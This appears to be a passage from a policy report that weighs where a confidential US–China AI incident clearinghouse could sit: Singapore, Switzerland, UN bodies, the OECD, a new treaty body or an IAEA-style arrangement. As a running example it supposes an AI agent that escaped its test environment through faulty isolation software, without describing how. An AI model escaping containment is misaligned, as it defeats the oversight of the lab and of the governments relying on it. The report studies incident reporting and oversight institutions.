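The ReCAAP centre's workload is small. It recorded 132 incidents in 2025, about one every three days. *Armed robberies against ships in Asia plunges 64%* (Mujibah, 2026) reported only 35 in the first half of 2026, down from 96 a year earlier. An AI clearinghouse would probably also begin with few reports, so ReCAAP may be a better guide to its size than the American aviation system.

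The fall in robberies is weak evidence of the centre's effectiveness, because ReCAAP ISC links it to arrests by the Indonesian authorities in July and August 2025. Indonesia is not a member of the centre. It and Malaysia signed the treaty in 2004, but the Centre for International Law's record of the treaty shows no ratification by either. The centre still works with both countries, but an AI clearinghouse could hardly do the same with the United States or China if either stayed out.

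A bigger difference is that ReCAAP's reports come mostly from governments. If a clearinghouse copied this arrangement, the American lab would have to report its escaped agent to an American focal point, perhaps CAISI, and could not keep its name from Washington. The treaty provides for shipowners to notify the centre directly "when appropriate", so direct reporting has some precedent, but a clearinghouse would have to make it the normal route.

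Piracy reports are also much less sensitive than AI incident reports would be. A report that a tanker's crew had been careless would not help a rival shipping company build better ships. The pirates who cause the harm do not belong to ReCAAP, whereas AI labs would be reporting their own failures to an office that also served their competitors.

### From public papers to private files

The exchanges show that Singapore is a good venue and has some of the skills an operator would need, but they are not evidence that it would be a good custodian of confidential information. Participants agreed on public research priorities, but they offered only what they were content to see published, and the organizers kept what most people agreed on. A clearinghouse would have to handle information that labs do not want published, including facts that the two sides dispute.

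A better argument for Singapore is its record as host of ReCAAP, the Asian anti-piracy agreement. For twenty years, governments that distrust one another have sent reports to an office in Singapore that promises not to release them without consent, and China has lent it staff. Governments would probably have stopped sending reports if the office had been careless with them. But each government chose what to send, and a breach that nobody noticed would not appear in the public record. ReCAAP makes it plausible that Singapore could protect moderately sensitive reports, but it cannot show how Singapore would handle a file that Washington or Beijing badly wanted.

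Leaving the original files with the labs would reduce the need for trust. The founders could also test the Singapore office before relying on it. In October 2026, officers from 13 ReCAAP countries, including China, practised filing incident reports in an exercise in Busan, according to The Maritime Executive's *ReCAAP ISC and Ministry of Oceans and Fisheries Hold Anti-Piracy Workshop* (2026). American and Chinese labs could do the same with invented escapes, and plant a different harmless detail in each report so that a leaked copy could be traced. A few months of these exercises would reveal a careless editor or a badly designed form, but much less about political pressure, because neither government would call in a favour from Singapore to get a report it knew was fictional.

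## The case for Switzerland

Singapore works with both Washington and Beijing as a matter of policy, which a later government could change. Switzerland's neutrality is a more formal commitment. The European powers recognized it as permanent in 1815, and the Swiss constitution has included it since 1848. Nobody appears to have proposed either country as the seat of a US–China clearinghouse, so the case for each has to rest on its record, which for Switzerland is mostly as a go-between for governments that refuse to talk to each other.

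### What neutrality promises

The law of neutrality applies only to wars between states. Its main rules are in two Hague Conventions of 1907, and most of them are military. A neutral state may not join the fighting or let the warring sides move troops and munitions across its territory, and its government may not supply either side with weapons. If it restricts arms sales by private firms, it must restrict them equally for both sides. The closest the conventions come to covering data is a rule on telegraph and telephone cables. A neutral state doesn't have to stop a warring country from using them, but any restriction must apply equally to both sides.

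Swiss neutrality policy is much broader, covering whatever the government does in peacetime to persuade others that the country would stay neutral in a war, such as keeping out of NATO. The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, has a lot of freedom to decide what that requires. Its *Neutrality Initiative*, an official guide to a referendum held in September 2026, describes neutrality as a way to protect Swiss security, independence and prosperity that also helps the country to mediate. In the government's view, neutrality leaves Switzerland free to work with other countries on security and to join sanctions.

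Swiss neutrality does not protect a clearinghouse's files. Switzerland would not breach its neutrality if a judge demanded the American lab's original report or ministers asked for a private briefing. Because the United States and China are not at war, the Hague rules on neutrality do not apply to their disputes over chips and tariffs. As in Singapore, the founders would need a written promise about data in the headquarters agreement, the treaty or contract that sets out a body's legal protections.

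Neutrality would matter more if the United States and China went to war, for example over Taiwan. Switzerland would already have a legal duty to stay out, while Singapore would have to decide whether to. But the clearinghouse would probably have little left to do, since both governments would almost certainly order their labs to stop sending reports. The Swiss government might also worry that passing on a report about a model in military use would count as military aid. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war offers little guidance on this, because its rules on communications were written for telegraphs and telephones.

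### A go-between for enemies

When two countries break off relations, each can ask a third country, called a protecting power, to look after its interests in the other. Switzerland did this for 35 states during the Second World War, and it began representing American interests in Iran in 1980. In January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the US government used an encrypted fax machine in the Swiss embassy in Tehran to urge Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador took the message to Iran's foreign minister, and the two governments exchanged more messages over the following days, according to the Wall Street Journal.

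The Swiss channel between Washington and Tehran worked in a crisis, whereas the Beijing–Washington hotline failed in 1999 and 2001. This may be partly because an ambassador in the same city can deliver a message by hand. But Iran also wanted to hear from Washington, and a go-between cannot create that willingness.

The Swiss diplomats had an easier job than a clearinghouse's staff would. Each government wrote its messages for the other to read, and the Swiss did not have to shorten them, judge whether they were true or hide who had sent them. The staff would have to do all of this with every report, and a government unhappy with their decisions could accuse them of bias.

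Protecting powers sometimes act as custodians. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a country that closes an embassy can entrust the building and its archives to a third state, provided the other country accepts that state. Governments therefore already have a recognized legal way to leave their papers with a neutral country. However, a protecting power doesn't need to read those papers, while a clearinghouse is useful only if its analysts read the files it receives.

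Geneva also has an unusual concentration of people who do this kind of work. Most of the world's governments keep diplomats there, largely because of the UN bodies in the city. The Canton of Geneva's programme for a July event on AI, *AI for Good*, includes the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the HD Centre, a private organization that mediates in armed conflicts. The Swiss government has approved 269 million francs to strengthen Geneva's role in international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

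Private mediators have already brought AI labs to Geneva. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts there, some from Tsinghua University, in July and October 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organization, convened the meetings, which were not made public for months. Singapore's exchanges attracted more companies, but they were meant to produce a public document. The Geneva talks are better evidence that labs will discuss safety in confidence with people from the other country, though they probably do not show that labs will hand over files.

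### American and Chinese officials in Geneva

American and Chinese ambassadors began negotiating in Geneva in August 1955, when Washington did not recognize the government in Beijing. Within six weeks they agreed that civilians stranded in each country could go home. The talks later moved to Warsaw and continued until 1970 without producing another agreement.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for one day of talks on AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in California six months earlier that officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI and how each country was handling them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use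 nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed.

The trade talks of 10 and 11 May 2025 had a clearer purpose and a much better result. American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%, high enough to stop much of the trade between the two countries. Bessent and He Lifeng agreed to cut the rates to 30% and 10% for 90 days and to set up a mechanism for further talks. Within three weeks each side was accusing the other of breaking the deal. The two sides repaired the deal in London in June, then met in Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur.

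These meetings show that both governments are comfortable in Geneva, but little ties them to it. They could move the trade talks to London at a few days' notice because they had set up nothing permanent in Switzerland. A clearinghouse with staff, servers and a headquarters agreement would be harder to move. The mechanism agreed in Geneva has still mattered for AI, because Bessent and He held their first AI talks in September 2026 as part of the trade consultations that grew out of it.

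The 2025 talks also showed, in a small way, that a host can have interests of its own. The day before they opened, Swiss ministers met Bessent to discuss American tariffs on Swiss goods. Any sensible government would have used the opportunity, and there is no sign that the meeting affected the Chinese delegation. But if those ministers had also been responsible for protecting a file that Washington wanted, Beijing would have had reason to wonder whether they had discussed the file too.

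### The 2027 summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit at Palexpo in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It follows summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office, BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as using AI to spread prosperity and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe.

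The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations for the summit. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to manage a scientific body that belongs to many governments. The ministry responsible for communications leads the work inside the administration, with help from the foreign and economics ministries. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs. Sponsors may contribute but will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

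The United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, also has a role in the Geneva meeting, but the Emirates and Switzerland describe it differently. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, said the Emirates would co-chair the meeting. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called the country a "partner", according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). The Swiss announcements of August 2026 name no co-chair.

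The Swiss engineering academy SATW interviewed Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who handles international AI policy, about the AI summit. The interview, *Geneva as a stage*, presents Switzerland as a "fair mediator between the major power blocs". But Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said in September that the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). A clearinghouse would do little for that goal, since it would work quietly and employ few people.

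Switzerland does not appear to have offered to host any lasting AI safety body, let alone one for the United States and China. The Swiss Federal Council says only that it wants the summit to produce lasting partnerships and initiatives. The government was more direct about a new UN panel on chemicals and pollution. Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to host new global anti-pollution body* reports that Switzerland openly offered to host the secretariat at the panel's first meeting, and a Swiss official argued that the panel needed to be well funded and well connected.

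Switzerland could still make an offer before June. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarizes a roundtable of 42 people and 52 written submissions on what the summit should achieve. Several contributors wanted a standing platform in Geneva or another permanent mechanism, and some suggested common formats for incident reports. One argued that Swiss neutrality would be credible only if the country actively engaged China. The summary includes no proposal to store confidential reports. The roundtable included people from Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia but nobody from a Chinese company.

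A body for two superpowers would also fit awkwardly with Parmelin's remarks to reporters in New Delhi in February. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that he urged smaller countries to organize so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. He could probably defend a clearinghouse that published its harmless alerts for everyone, but would find it harder to defend one that took Swiss money and kept everything between Washington and Beijing.

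### Sanctions and the September vote

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland said it would adopt the European Union's sanctions, and it has followed most of the later rounds. The law of neutrality allows this, because it restricts military help but not economic sanctions. But Russia stopped treating Switzerland as neutral. In August 2022 it refused to let the Swiss represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow as a protecting power, and said that Switzerland could no longer act as an intermediary. A clearinghouse, like a protecting power, needs the consent of both sides.

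China could worry from this that Switzerland might join any EU sanctions within days if China blockaded Taiwan. Depending on their wording, the sanctions might forbid technical assistance to Chinese AI companies, and a safety report explaining how to contain an agent could well count as such assistance. The clearinghouse could not then lawfully serve one of its two users unless its founding agreement exempted it.

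The Swiss have a fairly good reply to objections about their sanctions on Russia. Russia had invaded a neighbour, and nothing in the current rivalry between the United States and China is comparable. Although Moscow was angry, it still let Switzerland represent Russian interests in Georgia. Singapore also imposed sanctions on Russia, in March 2022, so founders who object to Switzerland on these grounds would have to object to Singapore too.

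Swiss opponents of the sanctions tried to prevent a repeat through a popular initiative that would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war, apart from UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of voters rejected it, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Every canton voted against it. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

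The vote makes Switzerland slightly less predictable as a host than it would otherwise have been, because neither Washington nor Beijing can know in advance what the government will decide. The stricter rule would not have helped a clearinghouse much, though, because it applied only to sanctions on countries at war. Switzerland could still have joined peacetime restrictions on selling technology to China, and the rule did not protect anybody's data. The large majority helps the founders because the question seems settled for some years, and they can negotiate with a government whose view of neutrality is well known.

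Switzerland's position on human rights online may matter more from day to day. In 2026 it chairs the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Rösti spoke for about forty countries at a UN meeting on AI in July and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. A country can hold these views and still guard files honestly, but chairing the coalition associates Switzerland with a group that China never joined and that is one of the 66 bodies Trump ordered American agencies to leave in January.

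### Crypto AG

The most damaging episode for Switzerland's reputation as a custodian involved Crypto AG, a company based near Zug that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Many of them trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had its engineers weaken some of the machines, which let the agencies read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020.

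That November, a Swiss parliamentary committee found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. The service had later used this knowledge to gather intelligence for itself, and had long failed to tell ministers. This is worse for a prospective host than if the Americans had fooled the Swiss, because a minister could promise in good faith that the clearinghouse's systems were secure while a Swiss agency knew that they weren't.

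China suspected Crypto AG of ties to the West, so it never bought the company's machines. If American intelligence compromised a clearinghouse as it had Crypto AG, it could read the Chinese labs' original reports, while American labs would have much less to fear. Chinese labs might respond by sending only reports whose exposure would do them little harm.

In Switzerland's defence, the scheme began during the Cold War, and the Swiss parliament published findings that embarrassed the country's own spies, which few countries would have done. The founders could buy compromised equipment in any country, so choosing Singapore would not remove the risk. Better protection would come from software that both governments can inspect, encryption keys that the labs generate themselves, and originals that never leave the labs' machines.

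### People and machines

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, train people who could judge a lab's account of an escaped AI agent. In 2024, researchers from ETH and several other institutions recovered hidden parts of language models made by OpenAI and Google. They warned the companies first and published after the companies had responded. A clearinghouse's staff would have to do much the same with a flaw in the software that isolates AI agents.

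The country also has Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Swiss researchers used it to train Apertus, an open language model released in 2025 that is far behind the frontier. Being behind helps Switzerland's case in the same way as Singapore's lack of a frontier lab. But digitalswitzerland's *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025), which the industry association coordinated with the communications office, criticized the country for having no strategy for what it wanted from AI. Switzerland also doesn't appear to have a national AI safety institute like those in Britain and Singapore.

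Contributors to the consultation by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation also pointed out that Switzerland has no large-scale AI computing service certified for private or regulated work. Alps is a research machine, so it would be an odd place to keep the American lab's logs. This should not matter much for most of a clearinghouse's work. An analyst could test the leaky isolation program on an ordinary server. Reproducing what the agent did would require the model itself, which the American lab probably wouldn't hand over even to a certified data centre.

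The Swiss have experience receiving confidential incident reports, though about cyberattacks rather than AI. Since 2004, a government office has run a closed network in which banks, power companies and other operators of important infrastructure warn one another about attacks. Since April 2025, such operators have also had to report serious attacks to the government within 24 hours. The people who run this system know how to get useful details from companies that are nervous about sharing them. But their office has belonged to the defence ministry since 2024, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want a foreign defence ministry to hold reports of its labs' failures. The clearinghouse could hire some of these people without using their office.

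Hiring Chinese analysts might be harder. A clearinghouse would need roughly as many of them as Americans, if only so that Chinese labs would believe its edits were fair. In 2024 ETH Zurich began screening applicants from China and some other countries more closely, to comply with export controls on sensitive technology. If ETH operated the clearinghouse, this screening might exclude some of the staff it most needed. The founders would do better to employ the analysts directly and settle their visas and security checks in the headquarters agreement.

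## The case for an international organization

An international organization created by treaty has its own legal existence, and no member can change its rules alone. In Singapore or Switzerland, a single parliament could rewrite the law under which a clearinghouse exists. Nobody appears to have proposed an international organization as the seat of a US–China clearinghouse either.

The host state usually promises that its police and courts will not search an international organization's offices or demand its papers. The staff usually promise to take no instructions from any government. An analyst from Shanghai who opened an American lab's file would be acting as an employee of the organization, and a Chinese official who asked the analyst for a copy would be breaking a commitment that China had signed.

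International organizations can also last a long time. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began in 1865 as a union of national telegraph services, and it has outlasted the kingdoms of Bavaria and Hanover, which helped found it. Some organizations have even continued operating after their host country withdrew. In 1992 the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. When Russia pulled out in 2015, the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

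An international organization still has offices in some country and needs its members' money. Members can leave, as Trump's order to withdraw the US from 66 bodies showed. The founders could place a clearinghouse inside the UN, attach it to the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), or create it through a new treaty.

| Route | AI work today | Members | How members decide | Rules for confidential papers |
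|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office beside the UN's AI panel | Scientific reports and a forum for governments | 193 states | One vote each in the General Assembly | General UN rules |
| ITU | Technical standards, an annual AI summit | 194 states; companies can join without a vote | One vote each, usually by consensus | General ITU rules |
| OECD | Incident definitions and tracking, company risk reports | 38 states, without China | Agreement of all members | OECD classification rules |
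| New treaty body | None | Whoever founds it | Whatever the treaty provides | Whatever the treaty provides |

### An office inside the United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and is led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with those other groups, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

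The Dialogue did not create a place to send confidential reports, and was not asked to. GDN Online reported that its purpose was to discuss how to set rules, not to forge a treaty. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

The General Assembly could still attach a small office to the panel by passing a resolution, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. The office would be covered by the UN's existing immunities, which rest on a 1946 convention. It would also inherit a 2007 rule that requires UN staff to treat documents as sensitive if an outsider supplied them in confidence. But that rule covers everything from personnel files to peacekeeping plans, and the office would need much stricter rules on which of its own analysts could open the American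 lab's logs.

Housing the clearinghouse with the panel would be awkward, because the panel's scientists are there to give every government the same evidence, while a clearinghouse has to keep most of its evidence from most governments. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in the panel's first report because they thought that would politicize its work. They would have more reason to worry if an office in the same building held secrets about American and Chinese companies. The panel could use yearly totals from a clearinghouse, such as how many agents had escaped from test environments, but it could get those without sharing a building.

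The UN's security record is poor. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of servers at its offices in Geneva and Vienna, and the UN did not tell the public or most of the affected staff. The New Humanitarian, a news organization, revealed the breach in January 2020. A private company in Europe would probably have had to notify a regulator, but the UN's immunity exempted it. If immunity prevented a judge from obtaining the American lab's report, it could also mean that the lab never learned of a theft, unless the founding rules required the staff to disclose it.

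#### The ITU

The ITU has a permanent staff and more than a century of experience in getting rival countries to agree on technical details. Companies and universities can join it, so frontier labs could take part directly. It already works on testing AI. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that sent people to Singapore's 2026 exchange, launched an initiative for organizations around the world to pool their methods of evaluating models.

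The ITU usually produces standards that anyone can read and follow. That experience would suit the incident form very well, since American and Chinese labs need to mean the same thing by "escape" or "near miss", but it is poor preparation for storing the completed forms. According to Tanner and colleagues, the priority of the ITU's newest AI body, the AI for Good Global Commission, is instead the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The commission has about 44 members, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and several heads of state, and first met on 8 July.

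Voting is a problem for either UN host. The United States and China would supply almost all the reports but have only two of more than 190 votes. A majority of the other members could vote to show the anonymised reports to every country, or to have the staff spend their time on training courses. The second possibility is quite realistic, because in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and computers) above everything else. Most of the other groups put safety first.

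### A convention and a deadline

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested something more ambitious to the General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He said governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves the details to later agreements. The UN's 1992 climate treaty, for example, is a framework convention, and countries first accepted binding emissions cuts in a separate protocol five years later.

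Balakrishnan also said the world might need a new institution to do for AI some of what the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. He mentioned common technical standards, testing before release and limits on what autonomous systems can do. In Garekar's account, he said nothing about collecting confidential reports. If a convention ever created a clearinghouse, it would probably do so through a later protocol, after most of the difficult bargaining.

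One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the European Union ratified it in May 2026. The convention commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI, but it does not set up an office to receive incident reports.

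The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came somewhat closer to the clearinghouse idea on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists his suggested starting points as safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

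The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that the framework should include common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also said that people trust aviation and medicine because governments hold the makers to account. But the American lab may well not report its escaped agent, even confidentially, if it expects the body that receives the report to hold it to account. The FAA asked NASA to collect pilots' reports because of the same problem. An oversight body and a clearinghouse could both exist, but they should not share files.

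Neither Balakrishnan's idea nor Guterres's call would by itself create a place to hold confidential reports. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office for most of the one-year period he set.

### The OECD

The OECD has done more than any UN body on the content of incident reports. It has published definitions of an AI incident and runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news stories. In February 2025 it proposed a common reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It also publishes companies' own accounts of how they manage risk, under a scheme the G7 started in Hiroshima. The OECD revised that scheme in May 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report efforts to make more use of the OECD's incident categories alongside the scheme.

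All this work deals with information that is already public or that companies are willing to publish. A monitor built from news stories would not have included the hypothetical escape, because nobody outside the lab noticed it. A clearinghouse could still use the form immediately.

One difficulty with the OECD as host is that China is not a member. Members decide by consensus, so the United States could block a change to the clearinghouse's rules but China could not. Inviting Chinese labs to send reports to an OECD office would not give China equal standing, even if the office treated them fairly.

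The OECD already hosts a body whose membership differs from its own. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has its secretariat at OECD headquarters in Paris but chooses its own members. The United States helped found it in 1989, and China joined in 2007. A clearinghouse could use the same arrangement, with the OECD providing offices, payroll and experts on incident reporting while a separate board with equal numbers of American and Chinese members set the rules. However, the OECD's 38 members would still employ the people who opened the Chinese labs' files, so the founders would need to make clear that OECD committees could not give those people orders.

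### A small body founded by treaty

A new treaty would let the founders write the mandate, membership and secrecy rules specifically for the clearinghouse. ReCAAP, the Asian anti-piracy agreement, shows that a small body can work under a treaty written for a single purpose. A clearinghouse treaty could forbid members from asking the staff for original reports and require the staff to destroy any they hold by a set date.

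A body with only the United States and China as members would be easy to set up but likely to deadlock over its director or its budget. An alternative is to include neutral members, as the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal does. Iran and the United States set up the tribunal in The Hague in 1981, with Algeria as mediator, to settle claims left over from the Iranian revolution. Each government appoints three of the nine judges, and those six choose the other three from neutral countries. In 1984 two of the Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague. The tribunal resumed work after Iran replaced them, and it has kept deciding cases for decades even though the two governments have no diplomatic relations.

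A clearinghouse's board could follow the model of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese and a few neutral members whom both sides had accepted in advance. Both Iran and the United States had something to lose if the tribunal collapsed, because Iran had agreed to let part of its frozen money pay successful American claimants. A clearinghouse would lack that advantage, since it could offer its members only the other side's reports.

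New bodies also start without trained staff, secure computers or a reputation. An existing organization could lend staff and computers, but the labs would have to decide whether to trust the new body before it had any record of protecting confidential information.

### China's new organization in Shanghai

The newest treaty body for AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin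 Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the ministry counted 38 founding members, which do not include the United States.

China ratified the agreement on 6 November and was the first country to do so, according to its Foreign Ministry. The organization was not yet operating. On 9 November, a ministry spokesman said China would keep working to get it running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, Xinhua reported.

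RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the organization's objectives. But capacity-building comes first in the official plan of work, followed by matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. The plan also includes an assurance that joining will not unnecessarily constrain members' AI development, according to Xinhua. None of the published aims involves handling confidential reports from labs.

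Some participants in a July discussion that the Brookings Institution helped run called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, they said it had no Western members and few African ones. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania were among the eight countries that signed at the end of the month, which increased its African membership.

Better commitments would not make WAICO a candidate to host the clearinghouse. It is based in Shanghai, so American labs would be sending reports of their worst failures to China, and no immunity that China granted would reassure them much. An equivalent body in San Francisco would be just as unacceptable to Chinese labs. WAICO could still be useful by translating the clearinghouse's harmless alerts and passing them on to its members, many of which will run Chinese or American models without building any.

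### How the IAEA keeps secrets

Balakrishnan named the IAEA as a model, and it is the best test of whether an international organization can protect information that states and companies guard closely. The agency, based in Vienna, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments send the agency accounts of their material and the designs of the plants that use it, and inspectors visit to check both.

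In the 1960s West German and Japanese companies feared, much as a frontier lab would today, that nuclear inspectors might carry their designs home to competitors. Partly to reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to the same inspections.

Governments dealt with the fear in the standard inspection agreement of 1971, which most countries without nuclear weapons have since adopted. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and may not pass what it learns to any other state, organization or person. It may share information with its board, on which 35 governments sit, and with staff who need it for inspections, but only as far as the work requires. The agency can publish even a summary of a country's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

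The agreement also lets a government keep an especially sensitive design at home instead of sending it to Vienna. Inspectors examine it on site and can return to see it again. A clearinghouse's analysts could likewise read the American lab's logs at the lab and leave the originals there.

Uranium enrichment plants were harder to inspect, because an inspector who walks among the centrifuges can learn how they work. In the early 1980s, six countries with an interest in the technology agreed on a compromise with the inspectors, who could enter the halls at short notice but had to follow agreed routes. They could check whether anyone had rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium, but they couldn't study the machines. Analysts at a clearinghouse would need similar limits so that they could confirm how an agent escaped without learning how the lab had trained it.

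Since 1997 a further model agreement has required the board to approve the agency's confidentiality rules and review them periodically. The rules must cover terms of employment and what happens after a suspected breach. Governments can also refuse individual inspectors, a right that protects them from spies but is easy to abuse. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. If Washington and Beijing could each reject analysts at a clearinghouse, the founders would have to limit how many each could reject.

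#### What has gone wrong

Leaks come most often from the exception that lets the board see confidential information. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its reports on Iran to member governments under restrictions, and journalists usually have them within hours. Even if the staff keep every secret, too many readers of the reports have an interest in publicizing them. A clearinghouse's board should therefore never receive incident reports, only accounts of how many arrived and whether the staff followed the rules.

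In November 2012, outside hackers published contact details for more than a hundred nuclear experts, which they had taken from an old IAEA server. The agency keeps inspection data on a separate, better protected network, and there was no sign that the hackers had reached it.

Espionage by members is more worrying. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the American government had been listening to phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Iranian diplomats. In May 2025 the agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. Both governments had promised to respect the agency's independence, and it had no means of punishing either. The United States and China are far more capable of such spying than Iran.

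Suspicion of a leak can do as much damage as a proven one. Iranian officials have for years accused International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors of passing information to Israel and the United States, without publishing convincing proof. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and Iranian politicians repeated the accusation. To investigate such claims quickly, a clearinghouse would need investigators whom both governments had already chosen.

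The IAEA's record is still respectable. For more than fifty years it has held commercially valuable designs from competing countries, and there is little public evidence that its inspectors have routinely passed them to rivals. But the agency has never held the most sensitive information of the United States or China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states, and they let inspectors into only the civilian plants they choose.

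The IAEA's inspectorate can keep almost everything it learns confidential, but a clearinghouse has to tell the Chinese lab something useful. A closer model is the system that the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run for reporting unusual events at nuclear power plants. Both the United States and China take part. National coordinators file the reports, and only participants can read them in full, so operators have less reason to leave out embarrassing details. This is good evidence that both countries will share technical failures through an international organization. However, the reports come through national authorities and dozens of countries can read them, so the system is better suited to information about a faulty valve than about an unreleased AI model.

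### Speed, numbers and blocs

Critics of international organizations usually object first that they are slow, and the UN offers many examples. Talks on a treaty to protect marine life in the high seas began in 2004. Governments adopted it in 2023, and it was due to take effect in January 2026, according to The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025). The UN's scientific panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, a clearinghouse that took 22 years to set up would come far too late.

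Treaties can also move fast when few governments have to agree or when something has frightened them. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months, and it came into force a month later. China's International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong, went from signature to operation in about five months in 2025, according to CRI (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. WAICO has been slower. More than fifteen months passed between China's proposal and its ratification, long enough for the tasks in the panel's estimate to double at least twice.

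The founders could open the clearinghouse before every parliament had ratified its agreement. The Moscow science centre opened in 1994 under a temporary protocol because Russia had not ratified the original agreement, and operated under it until Russia left. A clearinghouse could start the same way, with invented reports and harmless alerts. It should not accept real originals until its immunities were in force, so a temporary start would save less time than it seems.

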